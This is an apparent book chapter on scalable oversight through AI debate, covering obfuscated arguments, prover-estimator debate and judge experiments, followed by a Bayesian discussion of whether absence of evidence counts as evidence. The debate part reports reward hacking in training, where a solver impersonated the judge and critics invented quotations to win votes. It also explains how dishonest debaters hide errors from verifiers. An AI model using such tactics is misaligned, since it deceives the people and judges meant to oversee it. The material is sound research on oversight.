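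A short debate can settle a long calculation by repeatedly halving the part in dispute. Suppose the answer depends on a million steps. One debater states what the computer's memory would contain halfway through. If the answer is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, and the opponent picks a half to dispute. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after 20 halvings a single step remains, which the judge checks.

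A single prover can also convince a weak verifier of anything in PSPACE, as in the graph protocol, but only if every step has a precise mathematical description. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that this result fails when some steps depend on human judgment, such as whether a medical study has a clear flaw. Verification can still work in these cases if two provers compete.

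The opponent must know which half to dispute, and finding out may take as much work as the original calculation. A real debater may be unable to do that much work, even though an ideal one could.

*Doubly-efficient debate* gives a protocol in which the honest side can win with realistic effort, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. One debater writes out the whole argument, the other points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If the conclusion is false, some step must be wrong, and an opponent who can predict how people would judge each step can find the error by going through them all. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

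Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also allow for human judges who disagree. In their example, an AI system reviews the research on caffeine and learning and leaves out one study because it estimates that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the opposing AI objects, human raters assess that study. The first system wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

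The method applies to fewer problems than the original theory implied, because the debater must write out the complete argument and a person with enough time must be able to check it. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every part works.

### Errors that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but couldn't show where the argument failed. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

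They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. Nobody has published its factors, but a fast test shows it isn't prime. Suppose a dishonest debater claims it is prime, divides the range from 2 to the number's square root into 1,000 intervals, and asserts that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that exactly one of these assertions is false, but neither knows which. The honest debater disputes one interval, the dishonest one divides it again, and they repeat this until a single candidate remains for the judge to test. That candidate will almost certainly not be a factor, so the judge's check will support the dishonest side.

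The judge can't simply side with a debater who says that a long argument must contain an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Checking one randomly chosen step and finding it correct is very weak evidence that the argument is sound. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one error, the chosen step will be correct 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% in a sound argument, which gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.001.

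Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the RSA example to fool a real judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They were more concerned about their physics questions, including ones about an iceberg and a ball on a string. They could construct obfuscated arguments for all of these questions and saw no reliable way to tell those arguments from honest ones.

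In their method, the debater chooses a related sub-claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer was right and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer was wrong. The debater asserts this sub-claim as support for the answer, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, some of the sub-claims will be false, and together they can support almost anything.

An expert's knowledge may not help in a debate. Long experience can justify an expert's 90% confidence in an answer without enabling them to write an argument that a layperson could verify. When the opponent builds an argument from unfamiliar pieces, the expert may have no special insight into which piece is wrong.

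Barnes and Christiano found other problems easier to deal with. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. They addressed this with *cross-examination*, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate. The copy has no access to what was said after that point, so it has to commit to one meaning without being able to tell which would help.

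### Arguments that can survive a few errors

Barnes and Christiano suggested that a judge could still trust an argument that is short enough to check, or one that would be wrong only if it contained many errors. Two later protocols turn the second idea into a mathematical condition.

In *prover-estimator debate*, from the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the opponent estimates probabilities instead of having to find the error. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into sub-claims, and the estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that sub-claim. She gains only if she is right about the direction of Bob's mistake, and the amount depends on the size of the mistake. A human decides the last round.

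Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true but says they can't all be true. If Alice picks one and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so her average gain is zero. Bob can therefore reject the argument as a whole without identifying the error.

This protection has a price, because Bob can treat a sound argument in the same way. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument doesn't depend too delicately on each sub-claim. An argument is *$\rho$-stable* if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong,

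$$P(\text{the conclusion changes})\le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

A small $\rho$ means that a few errors are unlikely to overturn the conclusion. The table compares three arguments. The first two conclude that most of the 99 papers on a question support a claim, and the third is a proof.

| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Chance that a random supporting item is one of them | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
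| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| A proof with 99 steps, all necessary | 1 | 1% | 99 |

A conventional proof is therefore the least stable kind of argument. Prover-estimator debate rejects such an argument even when it is sound, unless Alice can find a more stable way to support the same claim. The protocol reduces the danger from obfuscated arguments, but it also rejects many sound ones.

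The protocol's guarantee against dishonest provers also holds only on average over many questions, so it can fail on a particular one. The proof's bound on Bob's work includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ sub-claims, which is about a billion when $q = 10$. The first version of the paper contained an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three researchers who then joined as co-authors found and corrected it.

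Those three and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026). Alice again divides her claim into sub-claims and states which are true. Bob first calculates from the argument's structure whether it is too unstable. If it is, Alice loses. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, favouring those the conclusion depends on most, and Alice divides that one. After $d$ rounds, a person judges the remaining sub-claim.

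If Alice's original claim is false, each run catches her with probability at least $1/\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of rounds. With $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, that is 1/64, so 191 runs give at least a 95% chance of catching her. If each claim had 99 sub-claims, checking everything would take about 970,000 human judgments. Bob doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false, and the guarantee covers every individual claim.

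The guarantee assumes that human judgments are always right. Errors accumulate over repeated runs, as they do in the random checks of the conference schedule. If people err on 3% of checks, an honest Alice passes all 191 runs only 0.3% of the time.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use only people's judgments, and no other information about how they make them. Handling unstable arguments efficiently will therefore require a further assumption about those judgments.

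All these guarantees concern only the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater with several ways to win can choose the one that best influences the judge's other beliefs.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

Many early experiments hid a source text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had debaters argue about a text that only they could read in full. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. With AI debaters, the results hardly differed (78% for debates and 80% for consultancies). In 2024 Khan and colleagues also hid the text, and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker AI judges. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found that when no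 text was hidden, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Hidden texts made debate look stronger because the judge had little chance of knowing the answer at the start, and because debaters could supply verified quotations, which are much harder to fake than other evidence.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people without a hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 played the consultant and both debaters. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, which the researchers chose so that about half of the participants would start with a wrong general belief. Where the split was uneven, they removed some responses at random.

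For example, participants first said whether supersonic aircraft exist. They then chose between two statements about US policy in the 1970s. The true one was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, they chose again. In each debate, both sides had three turns of up to 100 words.

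The table shows the results for people and for AI judges that started from their own knowledge. The p-values are adjusted for the number of comparisons.

| Judge | Procedure | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| 80 people | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| 89 people | Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
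| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | 0.041 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Debate mostly changed people's minds in the right direction. Of the 54 people who began with the wrong statement, 19 switched to the right one, while 4 of the 38 who began with the right statement switched to the wrong one. Consultancy changed more minds but did not improve accuracy, since 16 people switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. It also raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 for debate.

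The debate group's low starting accuracy makes its gain look larger, because it had more wrong answers to correct and fewer right ones to abandon. If the consultancy group had also started at 41.3%, and its members had switched answers at the same rates as they actually did, its accuracy would have *risen* by about 6 points. Debate would still have done better, but by about 10 points instead of 19.

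At the debate group's switching rates, a group that started 80% right would end up about 79% right. Debate would help only groups that started below about 77%. This may partly explain why most of the AI judges gained little, though GPT-5.2 improved from a high starting point.

Even after the debate, people were right 57.6% of the time (95% interval about 47% to 67%), which is not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance. They started below 50% because the false statements fitted a misconception that many of them held. A choice made after the debate was about 1.4 times as likely to be right as wrong, similar to the likelihood ratios for readers who saw explanations in the exam-problem study.

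The format probably held people back, because few of these debates could end in a fact the judge could check. In the supersonic example, the honest debater said Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other replied that nobody had built a supersonic aircraft reliable enough for commercial use. A judge who had never heard of Concorde had to choose between the two assertions, and the rules forbade looking anything up.

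Carro and colleagues' data don't support their further conclusion that the benefit transfers to related questions. The group that answered a different question after the debate scored 58.4% (95% interval 49% to 67%), which was not distinguishable from chance (p = 1.0). The researchers emphasise that this score is close to the main debate group's 57.6%, but the interval for the difference between the groups runs from −15 to +13 points, which is wide enough to be consistent with no transfer at all.

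Combining judges' answers seemed to help. The researchers formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and the majority's accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussing a debate in small groups made people more confident but no more accurate (63.0% before and 62.2% after).

To give AI judges a starting point more like people's, the researchers told each model to hold either the right or the wrong general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but left Claude Sonnet 4's at about 51%. These figures are hard to interpret because a model that kept to its assigned belief may simply have been following instructions. Even so, the paper's title is too sweeping, since some AI judges did improve. All five of the larger models, working from their own knowledge, also ended up far more accurate than the people.

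Prior beliefs also mattered in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Both groups judged claims more accurately after debate than after consultancy. Among people with mainstream views whose judgments stayed wrong, consultancy increased their confidence more than debate did.

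The critic's ability seems to decide whether debate helps an AI judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Training with a critic

All these experiments used models that hadn't been trained to debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model to play two roles on competition-style mathematics problems. It wrote a solution as Alice and a critique as Bob. A weaker judge model, whose abilities stayed fixed, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. In a comparison run without a critic, the judge saw only the solution.

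Without a critic, Alice learned to deceive the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and these tricks didn't appear. Peak accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, while training on the known answers reached 77.3%. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has begun to fall, and so can't stop training at the best moment.

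The critiques varied in quality. Some pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, while others complained about the wording of the problem, for example that it didn't say whether a number had to be real. When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and put his accusations in bold or capital letters. In early trials with no word limit, he won almost every time by writing at great length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also left him less room to explain a subtle error.

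Bob had instructions to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because his reward was higher when the judge voted against Alice. His objections, like the two-sided explanations, are therefore useful only if the judge can check them.

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026, with less encouraging results. Solutions became more accurate, but the critic also learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. In a related method, which Li and colleagues say developers have already used on a large scale, one model criticises a mathematical proof and another criticises the critique. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that, instead of competing, the systems work together to reduce a disagreement to simple points that a weak judge can check.

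### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Irving, Christiano and Amodei's case for debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Obfuscated arguments show that this isn't true in general, even when the two sides are equally capable. The training experiments provide some of the most direct evidence on whether it is true often enough for debate to be useful.

In one test, Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers. During training, she began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, apparently because that was an easier way to win votes. The same thing happened without a critic, so the test doesn't show that refutation defeated convincing lies, only that they were hard to produce at first.

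Critics can lie too, and then Alice has to refute them. When Bob had the last word, his made-up claims often fooled the weakened judge. Letting Alice reply made the verdicts more reliable and brought her accuracy close to its level with the stronger judge.

Kenton and colleagues also tested separately whether Bob could find errors and whether he could convince the judge of them. They trained him with the right answers available, on solutions that no longer changed. Bob learned to say accurately whether a solution was correct when that was his task, but he improved only slowly when he had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade, or its votes too erratic, for Bob to learn from them.

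Carro and colleagues suggest that results from their panels of three AI judges, all copies of the same model, may challenge the claim. After a debate, outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer 26% of the time and corrected a wrong one 18% of the time. But the difference wasn't statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the judges' confidence, and it reversed in panels of different models. Giving in to a majority also differs from losing an argument to a liar, so these results are only weak evidence about debate itself.

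## Whether failing to find a reason for a claim is evidence against it

People usually quote the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" against someone who has jumped to a conclusion. The astronomer Carl Sagan aimed it at the argument that there is no intelligent life on other planets because nobody has evidence of any. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, used it in 2002 about weapons inspectors' failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. (Searches after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles either.)

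The philosopher Matthew Brewer traces the slogan to 1895, when one geologist attributed it to another, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell argued from missing evidence. Some geologists believed that floating ice had dropped Britain's stray boulders while the land was under the sea. Bell replied that a sea that high would have left traces all over the country, and it hadn't. The slogan and Bell's argument are consistent, because how much a missing trace counts as evidence depends on how likely someone was to find it if it existed.

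### The Bayesian reply

Let $H$ be a claim and $E$ a piece of evidence that a search might turn up. Suppose that finding $E$ would make $H$ more probable. Before the search,

$$P(H)=P(E)\,P(H\mid E)+P(\text{not-}E)\,P(H\mid \text{not-}E)$$

so $P(H)$ is a weighted average of its two possible later values. If one of them is above the average, the other must be below it. Rearranging the equation gives the size of the drop:

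$$P(H)-P(H\mid\text{not-}E)=\frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not-}E)}\,\bigl[P(H\mid E)-P(H)\bigr]$$

If there was only a 1% chance of finding $E$, not finding it lowers the probability of $H$ by 1/99 as much as finding it would have raised it. The slogan is therefore false as a statement about probability, though it is often nearly true.

Yudkowsky's *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* uses the example of testimony by the California politician Earl Warren in February 1942. When a questioner pointed out that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested that they were saving their sabotage for a co-ordinated attack. But sabotage would have been evidence of an organised network, so its absence had to be evidence against one, even if weak. Warren could reject this conclusion only by claiming that sabotage would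 have been reassuring.

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives three conditions for the reply. The evaluator must not already be certain of $H$, the evidence must be more probable if $H$ is true, and the evaluator must take everything else they know into account. Finding no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has visited. It isn't evidence if a friend staying there always covers the tracks, or if nobody has looked outside, since a person who doesn't look sees no tracks whether or not a bear came.

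Tuzet, in *On the Absence of Evidence*, would apply the slogan only to that last case. Not knowing whether there are footprints in the snow is an absence of evidence, but knowing that there are none is *negative evidence*.

### How much an unsuccessful search is worth

Let $s$ be the chance that the search finds evidence for $H$ if $H$ is true, and $f$ the chance that it finds apparently equally good evidence if $H$ is false. The likelihood ratio of finding nothing is

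$$\frac{P(\text{nothing found}\mid H)}{P(\text{nothing found}\mid \text{not-}H)}=\frac{1-s}{1-f}$$

The table gives three hypothetical searches, each for a claim that starts at 50%.

| Chance of finding evidence if $H$ is true | Same chance if $H$ is false | Likelihood ratio if found | Likelihood ratio if not found | Probability of $H$ after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 0.10 | 9% |
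| 50% | 1% | 50 | 0.51 | 34% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 100 | 0.99 | 49.8% |

The last search is for the strongest evidence of the three, but its failure is almost no evidence against the claim. Elliott Sober (2009) discusses a real example, the search for fossils intermediate between two species that may share an ancestor. Few animals become fossils and people find few of those, so an expedition that finds no intermediate hardly weakens the case for common ancestry. Any other fossils the expedition finds are also evidence, and may count for or against it.

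Palaeontologists once thought the coelacanth, a large fish, had died out in the Cretaceous period, because they knew of no later fossils. In 1938 a fishing crew caught a live one off South Africa. Britain's ministers and health officials made a more harmful mistake during the BSE epidemic in cattle, when they repeatedly said there was no evidence that beef was unsafe. A human disease that takes years to appear would have produced few or no cases by then, whether or not beef was dangerous. In 1996 the government announced a probable link between BSE and a fatal human brain disease.

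Estimating $s$ is often hard. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, points out that the chance of finding a fossil depends on how the animal lived, where it died and what later happened to the rock, and that scientists can reasonably disagree about all of these. If they find the fossil, the disagreement doesn't matter, because the animal must have existed. If they don't, one scientist may conclude that the animal probably never existed and another that nobody has looked hard enough. Strevens therefore takes the slogan to mean that absence of evidence is not usually *objective* evidence of absence.

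This seems a fair reading, but $s$ can sometimes be measured. Airport authorities do this by sending testers through security with hidden dummy weapons and counting how many the screeners miss. Without such a measurement, a report that "we searched and found nothing" omits $s$, the number the reader most needs.

Brewer defends giving weight to missing evidence even when $s$ is small, using the debate about when plate tectonics began. Some geologists think that rocks such as blueschist form only where one plate slides beneath another, and such rocks are missing from the record before about a billion years ago. Robert Stern infers that the present episode of plate tectonics began around then. Others reply that older blueschist may have eroded away, or may not have formed when the Earth was hotter. Brewer argues that geologists should still treat the gap as evidence, because doing so leads them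 to investigate these possibilities. That is a good reason to explore Stern's hypothesis but not to believe it. Stern himself argues more conventionally that even older rocks preserve other signs of plate movement, so rocks from the period in between should have preserved them too. If he is right, $s$ is larger than his critics suppose.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

An *argument from ignorance* concludes that a claim is true because nobody has proved it false, or false because nobody has proved it true. Logic textbooks usually list it as a fallacy. Tuzet shows why with two arguments about silicone breast implants: they are safe because there is no scientific proof that they are unsafe, and they are unsafe because there is no scientific proof that they are safe. Someone who had read no research could make either argument.

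Other arguments of this form are good. If a train timetable lists no 6.15 to Oxford, that is an excellent reason to think there isn't one. *Arguing from Ignorance* gives two conditions for a good argument of this kind. The body of knowledge must be complete on the subject, as a timetable is meant to be, and someone must have searched it extensively. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton expressed the same requirement as a premise, "if A were true, A would be known to be true".

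The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford gave a Bayesian analysis of arguments from ignorance in a series of papers from 2004 onwards. On their account, the strength of such an argument depends on the quality of the search and how plausible the conclusion was beforehand, not on the argument's form. People in their experiments judged in roughly this way. They were more convinced that a drug had no side effects when many studies had failed to find any than when only one had. They were somewhat more convinced by the corresponding arguments that a drug did have side effects because studies had found them. That is also reasonable for any test that misses real effects more often than it reports false ones.

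In law, an argument from ignorance can be about what to *do*. A defence lawyer may argue that the court must acquit because the prosecution hasn't proved the client's guilt. The presumption of innocence makes this a good argument even if the client is probably guilty. Tuzet distinguishes what a court should treat as true from what is plausibly true, and only the second depends on how likely a search was to succeed. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* also holds that some arguments from ignorance are convincing even when we wouldn't necessarily have known if their conclusions were false.

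Most people leave most of their searching to others. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examines the resulting inference in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, sets out five conditions that Goldberg's account places on it:

1. Some source would report on matters of this kind.
2. The source reliably uncovers and publishes such facts.
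3. Enough time has passed for it to do so.
4. The person hasn't come across a report.
5. The person would have come across a report if there had been one.

A New Yorker who overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States can reject the story because her newspaper would have reported it. Bayruns García compares her with a white factory worker in Detroit in the 1980s who hears that the police keep stopping Black drivers without cause. He reasons the same way and dismisses the claim because his newspaper hasn't reported it. But if prejudice made his paper less likely to investigate or print such stories, the lack of coverage was very weak evidence against the claim.

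The probabilities of these conditions multiply. If a source has a 90% chance of uncovering a fact and a 90% chance of publishing it in time, and the reader has a 90% chance of seeing the report, the reader would hear of the fact 73% of the time. If the source never reports such things falsely, silence then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.27. If the chance of publication is only 20%, the ratio is 0.84.

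Such gaps can also have causes other than prejudice. In Illinois Times, Goldberg recalls telling a friend that extreme poverty worldwide had fallen greatly over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, saying he would have heard about it. But newspapers report sudden events much more readily than slow improvements.

The same inference may support trust in experts. Hrishikesh Joshi has argued that laypeople lose their grounds for believing experts if they don't see the experts answer objections, including poor objections. *Social Epistemic Warrant?* (2026) replies that laypeople are no better at judging the answers than the objections. It argues that their trust rests instead on a conditional like Goldberg's, presumably that if an objection had been serious, they would have heard about it.

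### Eva and Hartmann's theorem

Failing to find an argument for a claim is harder to treat as evidence than failing to find a fossil, because it isn't obvious how the failure should change the claim's probability. Eva and Hartmann (2017) offer a way to work this out in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*. They borrow their method from *The No Alternatives Argument*, in which Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2013) asked when scientists' failure to find a rival to a theory supports that theory.

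Let $F$ be the statement "I have not yet found a good argument for $H$", and let $N$ be the unknown number of good arguments for $H$ that exist, discovered or not. Write $y_i$ for the probability that $N=i$, $h_i$ for the probability of $H$ if $N=i$, and $f_i$ for the probability of $F$ if $N=i$. There are four premises:

1. The evaluator is not certain how many good arguments exist, so every $y_i$ is less than 1.
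2. More good arguments make $H$ more likely, or at least no less likely, so $h_i$ never falls as $i$ rises.
3. More good arguments make failure less likely, or at least no more likely, so $f_i$ never rises as $i$ rises.
4. Failure bears on $H$ only through the number of good arguments. Someone who knew $N$ would learn nothing more about $H$ from $F$.

The theorem says that $P(H\mid F)<P(H)$ if there are two numbers $i<j$, both with some probability of being the true one, such that $f_i>f_j$ and $h_i<h_j$. In words, it must be possible that there are more good arguments than some smaller number, and the extra ones must make a difference both to the chance of failure and to the probability of $H$. (The online preprint prints $i>j$, which contradicts the second and third premises.)

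The proof is short. By premise 4, the probability that $H$ and $F$ are both true is $\sum_i y_i h_i f_i$. Because the $y_i$ add up to 1, multiplying out the right-hand side below confirms that

$$P(H\text{ and }F)-P(H)\,P(F)=\sum_{i<j}y_i\,y_j\,(h_i-h_j)(f_i-f_j)$$

The left-hand side is the covariance of $h$ and $f$, which measures whether they rise and fall together. On the right, $h_i-h_j$ is never positive and $f_i-f_j$ is never negative, so no term is positive. The pair that the theorem requires makes at least one term negative, so the sum is negative. Dividing by $P(F)$ gives $P(H\mid F)<P(H)$.

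For example, suppose an evaluator gives a 50% chance that there is no good argument for a claim, 30% that there is one and 20% that there are two. The claim is 30% likely to be true if there is none, 70% if there is one and 90% if there are two, which makes it 54% likely overall. The effect of failure depends on the chance of finding each argument that exists, assuming that the finds are independent:

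| Chance of finding each existing argument | Probability of the claim after finding none |
|---|---|
| 5% | 53% |
| 40% | 45% |
| 95% | 31% |
| 100% | 30% |

Even a perfect search that finds nothing cannot lower the claim's probability below 30%, because that is how likely the claim is to be true if no good argument exists. This lower limit, $h_0$, matters as much as the quality of the search.

The theorem gives only the direction of the change, not its size. Dawid has since argued, in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, that the corresponding effect for scientific theories is significant under assumptions that are plausible in a successful research field. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the original proof begs the question, since it can't persuade anyone who doubts that theories gain support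 in this way. This objection is weaker against Eva and Hartmann's version, because even a strict empiricist can agree that claims with good arguments behind them are true more often than claims without.

### Do the premises hold?

The first premise is easy to accept, but it depends on what counts as one good argument. Every true claim has a sound argument of the form "$H$, therefore $H$", and any argument can be reworded into ten. So a good argument must not be circular, and trivial variants must count as the same argument. In practice it is probably enough to ask whether any good argument exists, which makes $N$ either 0 or 1.

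The second premise can fail on disputed questions. Suppose historians disagree about whether a letter is a forgery. The more documents survive from the period, the more good arguments there will be on both sides. A large number of arguments for forgery might then indicate only that many documents survive.

The third premise fails if someone hides the arguments more carefully when there are more of them. Usually it holds but has little effect. A person who hasn't searched is certain to have found nothing, so $f_i=1$ for every $i$ and the theorem doesn't apply. The same is nearly true of someone who spends ten minutes on a question outside their field. Kraay (2024), in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, considers a similar problem about theodicies, which are explanations of why God would permit evil. Philosophers haven't found a satisfactory one. Kraay endorses the view that we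 can conclude there is none only if it is reasonable to believe that we would probably know of one if it existed. In Bayesian terms, the failure to find a theodicy can be *some* evidence against its existence under a weaker condition, but concluding that none exists requires something like Kraay's condition.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because whether $H$ is true can affect how easy the arguments for it are to find. For example, if $H$ is the claim that a company is skilled at hiding its accidents, its being true makes the evidence for it harder to find, however many incriminating documents there are. Eva and Hartmann's own example, the existence of God, has the opposite problem. Suppose someone knows there are ten good arguments for God's existence but has found none of them. A God who wanted people to believe would presumably have made at least one of the ten easy to find,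 so the failure is still evidence against God's existence, though Eva and Hartmann say that this person should draw no conclusion from it.

A related worry is that a hard question may both have few good arguments and make them difficult to find. For scientific theories, *A Note on "The No Alternatives Argument"* (2014) proves that the argument's main theorem holds without assuming that difficulty and the number of alternatives are independent.

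### Searching on both sides

Eva and Hartmann think the most pressing objection to their reasoning is that it works equally well against not-$H$. A person who has found no good argument that God exists, and none that God doesn't, could use the theorem to lower the probability of either claim. Eva and Hartmann accept that anyone who considers only one of these failures to find an argument is ignoring relevant evidence.

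They reply that a person sometimes has beliefs about the possible arguments for $H$ but none about the possible arguments against it. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, whose 1971 remark about God prompted the paper, thought that claims of existence were like this. People have no proof that green goblins don't exist beyond the lack of any good reason to suppose that they do. If Hanson is right, someone who has looked for reasons to believe in goblins and found none has considered everything there is to consider.

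Hanson's claim is too strong, because there are independent arguments against many claims of existence. The conservation of energy rules out a perpetual motion machine, and counting factors of 2 proves that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^2=2b^2$. The existence of evil is an argument against God, whether or not it is a good one. Suspending judgment about such arguments doesn't avoid the objection either, because someone who has looked for them and found none has learned something.

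A better reply is that the two failures needn't cancel. In another of Eva and Hartmann's examples, someone leaves a fan on overnight because there is no good reason to think it dangerous. Suppose that if it were dangerous, a search would find a good reason to think so 80% of the time, since fires make news and manufacturers print warnings. If it is safe, a search for a good argument that it is safe might succeed only 30% of the time, because few people publish such arguments. Let each search also have a 5% chance of producing a misleading argument for the wrong side. If the searches are independent, finding nothing on either side has a likelihood ratio of

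$$\underbrace{\frac{0.20}{0.95}}_{\text{no reason to think it dangerous}}\times\underbrace{\frac{0.95}{0.70}}_{\text{no reason to think it safe}}\approx0.29$$

for the claim that the fan is dangerous. The double failure favours safety because danger would have been easier to discover. If both searches had been equally good, the ratio would have been exactly 1. The evaluator therefore has to search both sides and ask which search was more likely to succeed.

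### Claims that are true for no accessible reason

Nobody will ever know whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on his head when he died. Whichever answer is true, no one can find an argument for it, so failing to find one leaves the probability of each answer at 50%.

Some philosophers believe that there are *brute facts*, which have no explanation. The mass of the electron may be one of them. But physicists have measured it very precisely, so they have excellent reasons to believe the value even if nothing explains it. A failed search for an explanation is evidence against a claim only if the claim would probably have an explanation that people could find if it were true.

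Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 a result about consistent formal systems that include basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program could list. In any such system, some true statements about whole numbers can't be proved. A stronger system of this kind may prove them, but it will leave others unprovable. So if a "good argument" means a proof in one fixed system, $h_0$ is above zero for many claims.

The length of proofs is probably a greater obstacle in practice. No general formula can calculate, from the length of a statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. With such a formula, a program could decide whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to that limit, and no program can decide this for all statements. Even the shortest proofs of some short theorems must therefore be far too long for anyone to find. Mathematicians have tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for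 more than 160 years without success. Their failure is some evidence against it, but not much, because they never expected a proof to be easy to find if the hypothesis was true.

Mathematicians do, however, expect there to be a reason for anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence. Timothy Gowers calls this the *no-coincidence principle*. In 1978 John McKay noticed that 196,884, a coefficient of an important function in number theory, is one more than 196,883, a number connected with a huge symmetrical structure called the monster group. The two subjects seemed unrelated. Mathematicians then found more matches, and in 1992 Richard Borcherds proved that a connection between the two subjects produces them.

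The principle doesn't imply that a pattern will continue. The formula $n^2+n+41$ gives a prime for every $n$ from 0 to 39, which would be a remarkable coincidence if there were no reason for it. The reason is a special property of the number 163, which is $4\times41-1$. But that reason covers only those values of $n$, and the pattern fails at $n=40$.

The no-coincidence principle does affect $h_0$. If someone claims that a complicated formula gives a prime for every $n$, then without a structural reason the formula would have to give a prime by chance every time. So $h_0$ is practically zero, and a competent but unsuccessful search for a reason counts heavily against the claim. The claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes is different. A million is the sum of two primes in 5,402 ways, and larger even numbers tend to have more, so by the principle an exception, rather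 than the claim, would need a reason. Failing to find a structural reason for the claim therefore counts little against it, and failing to find a reason for an exception counts somewhat in the claim's favour.

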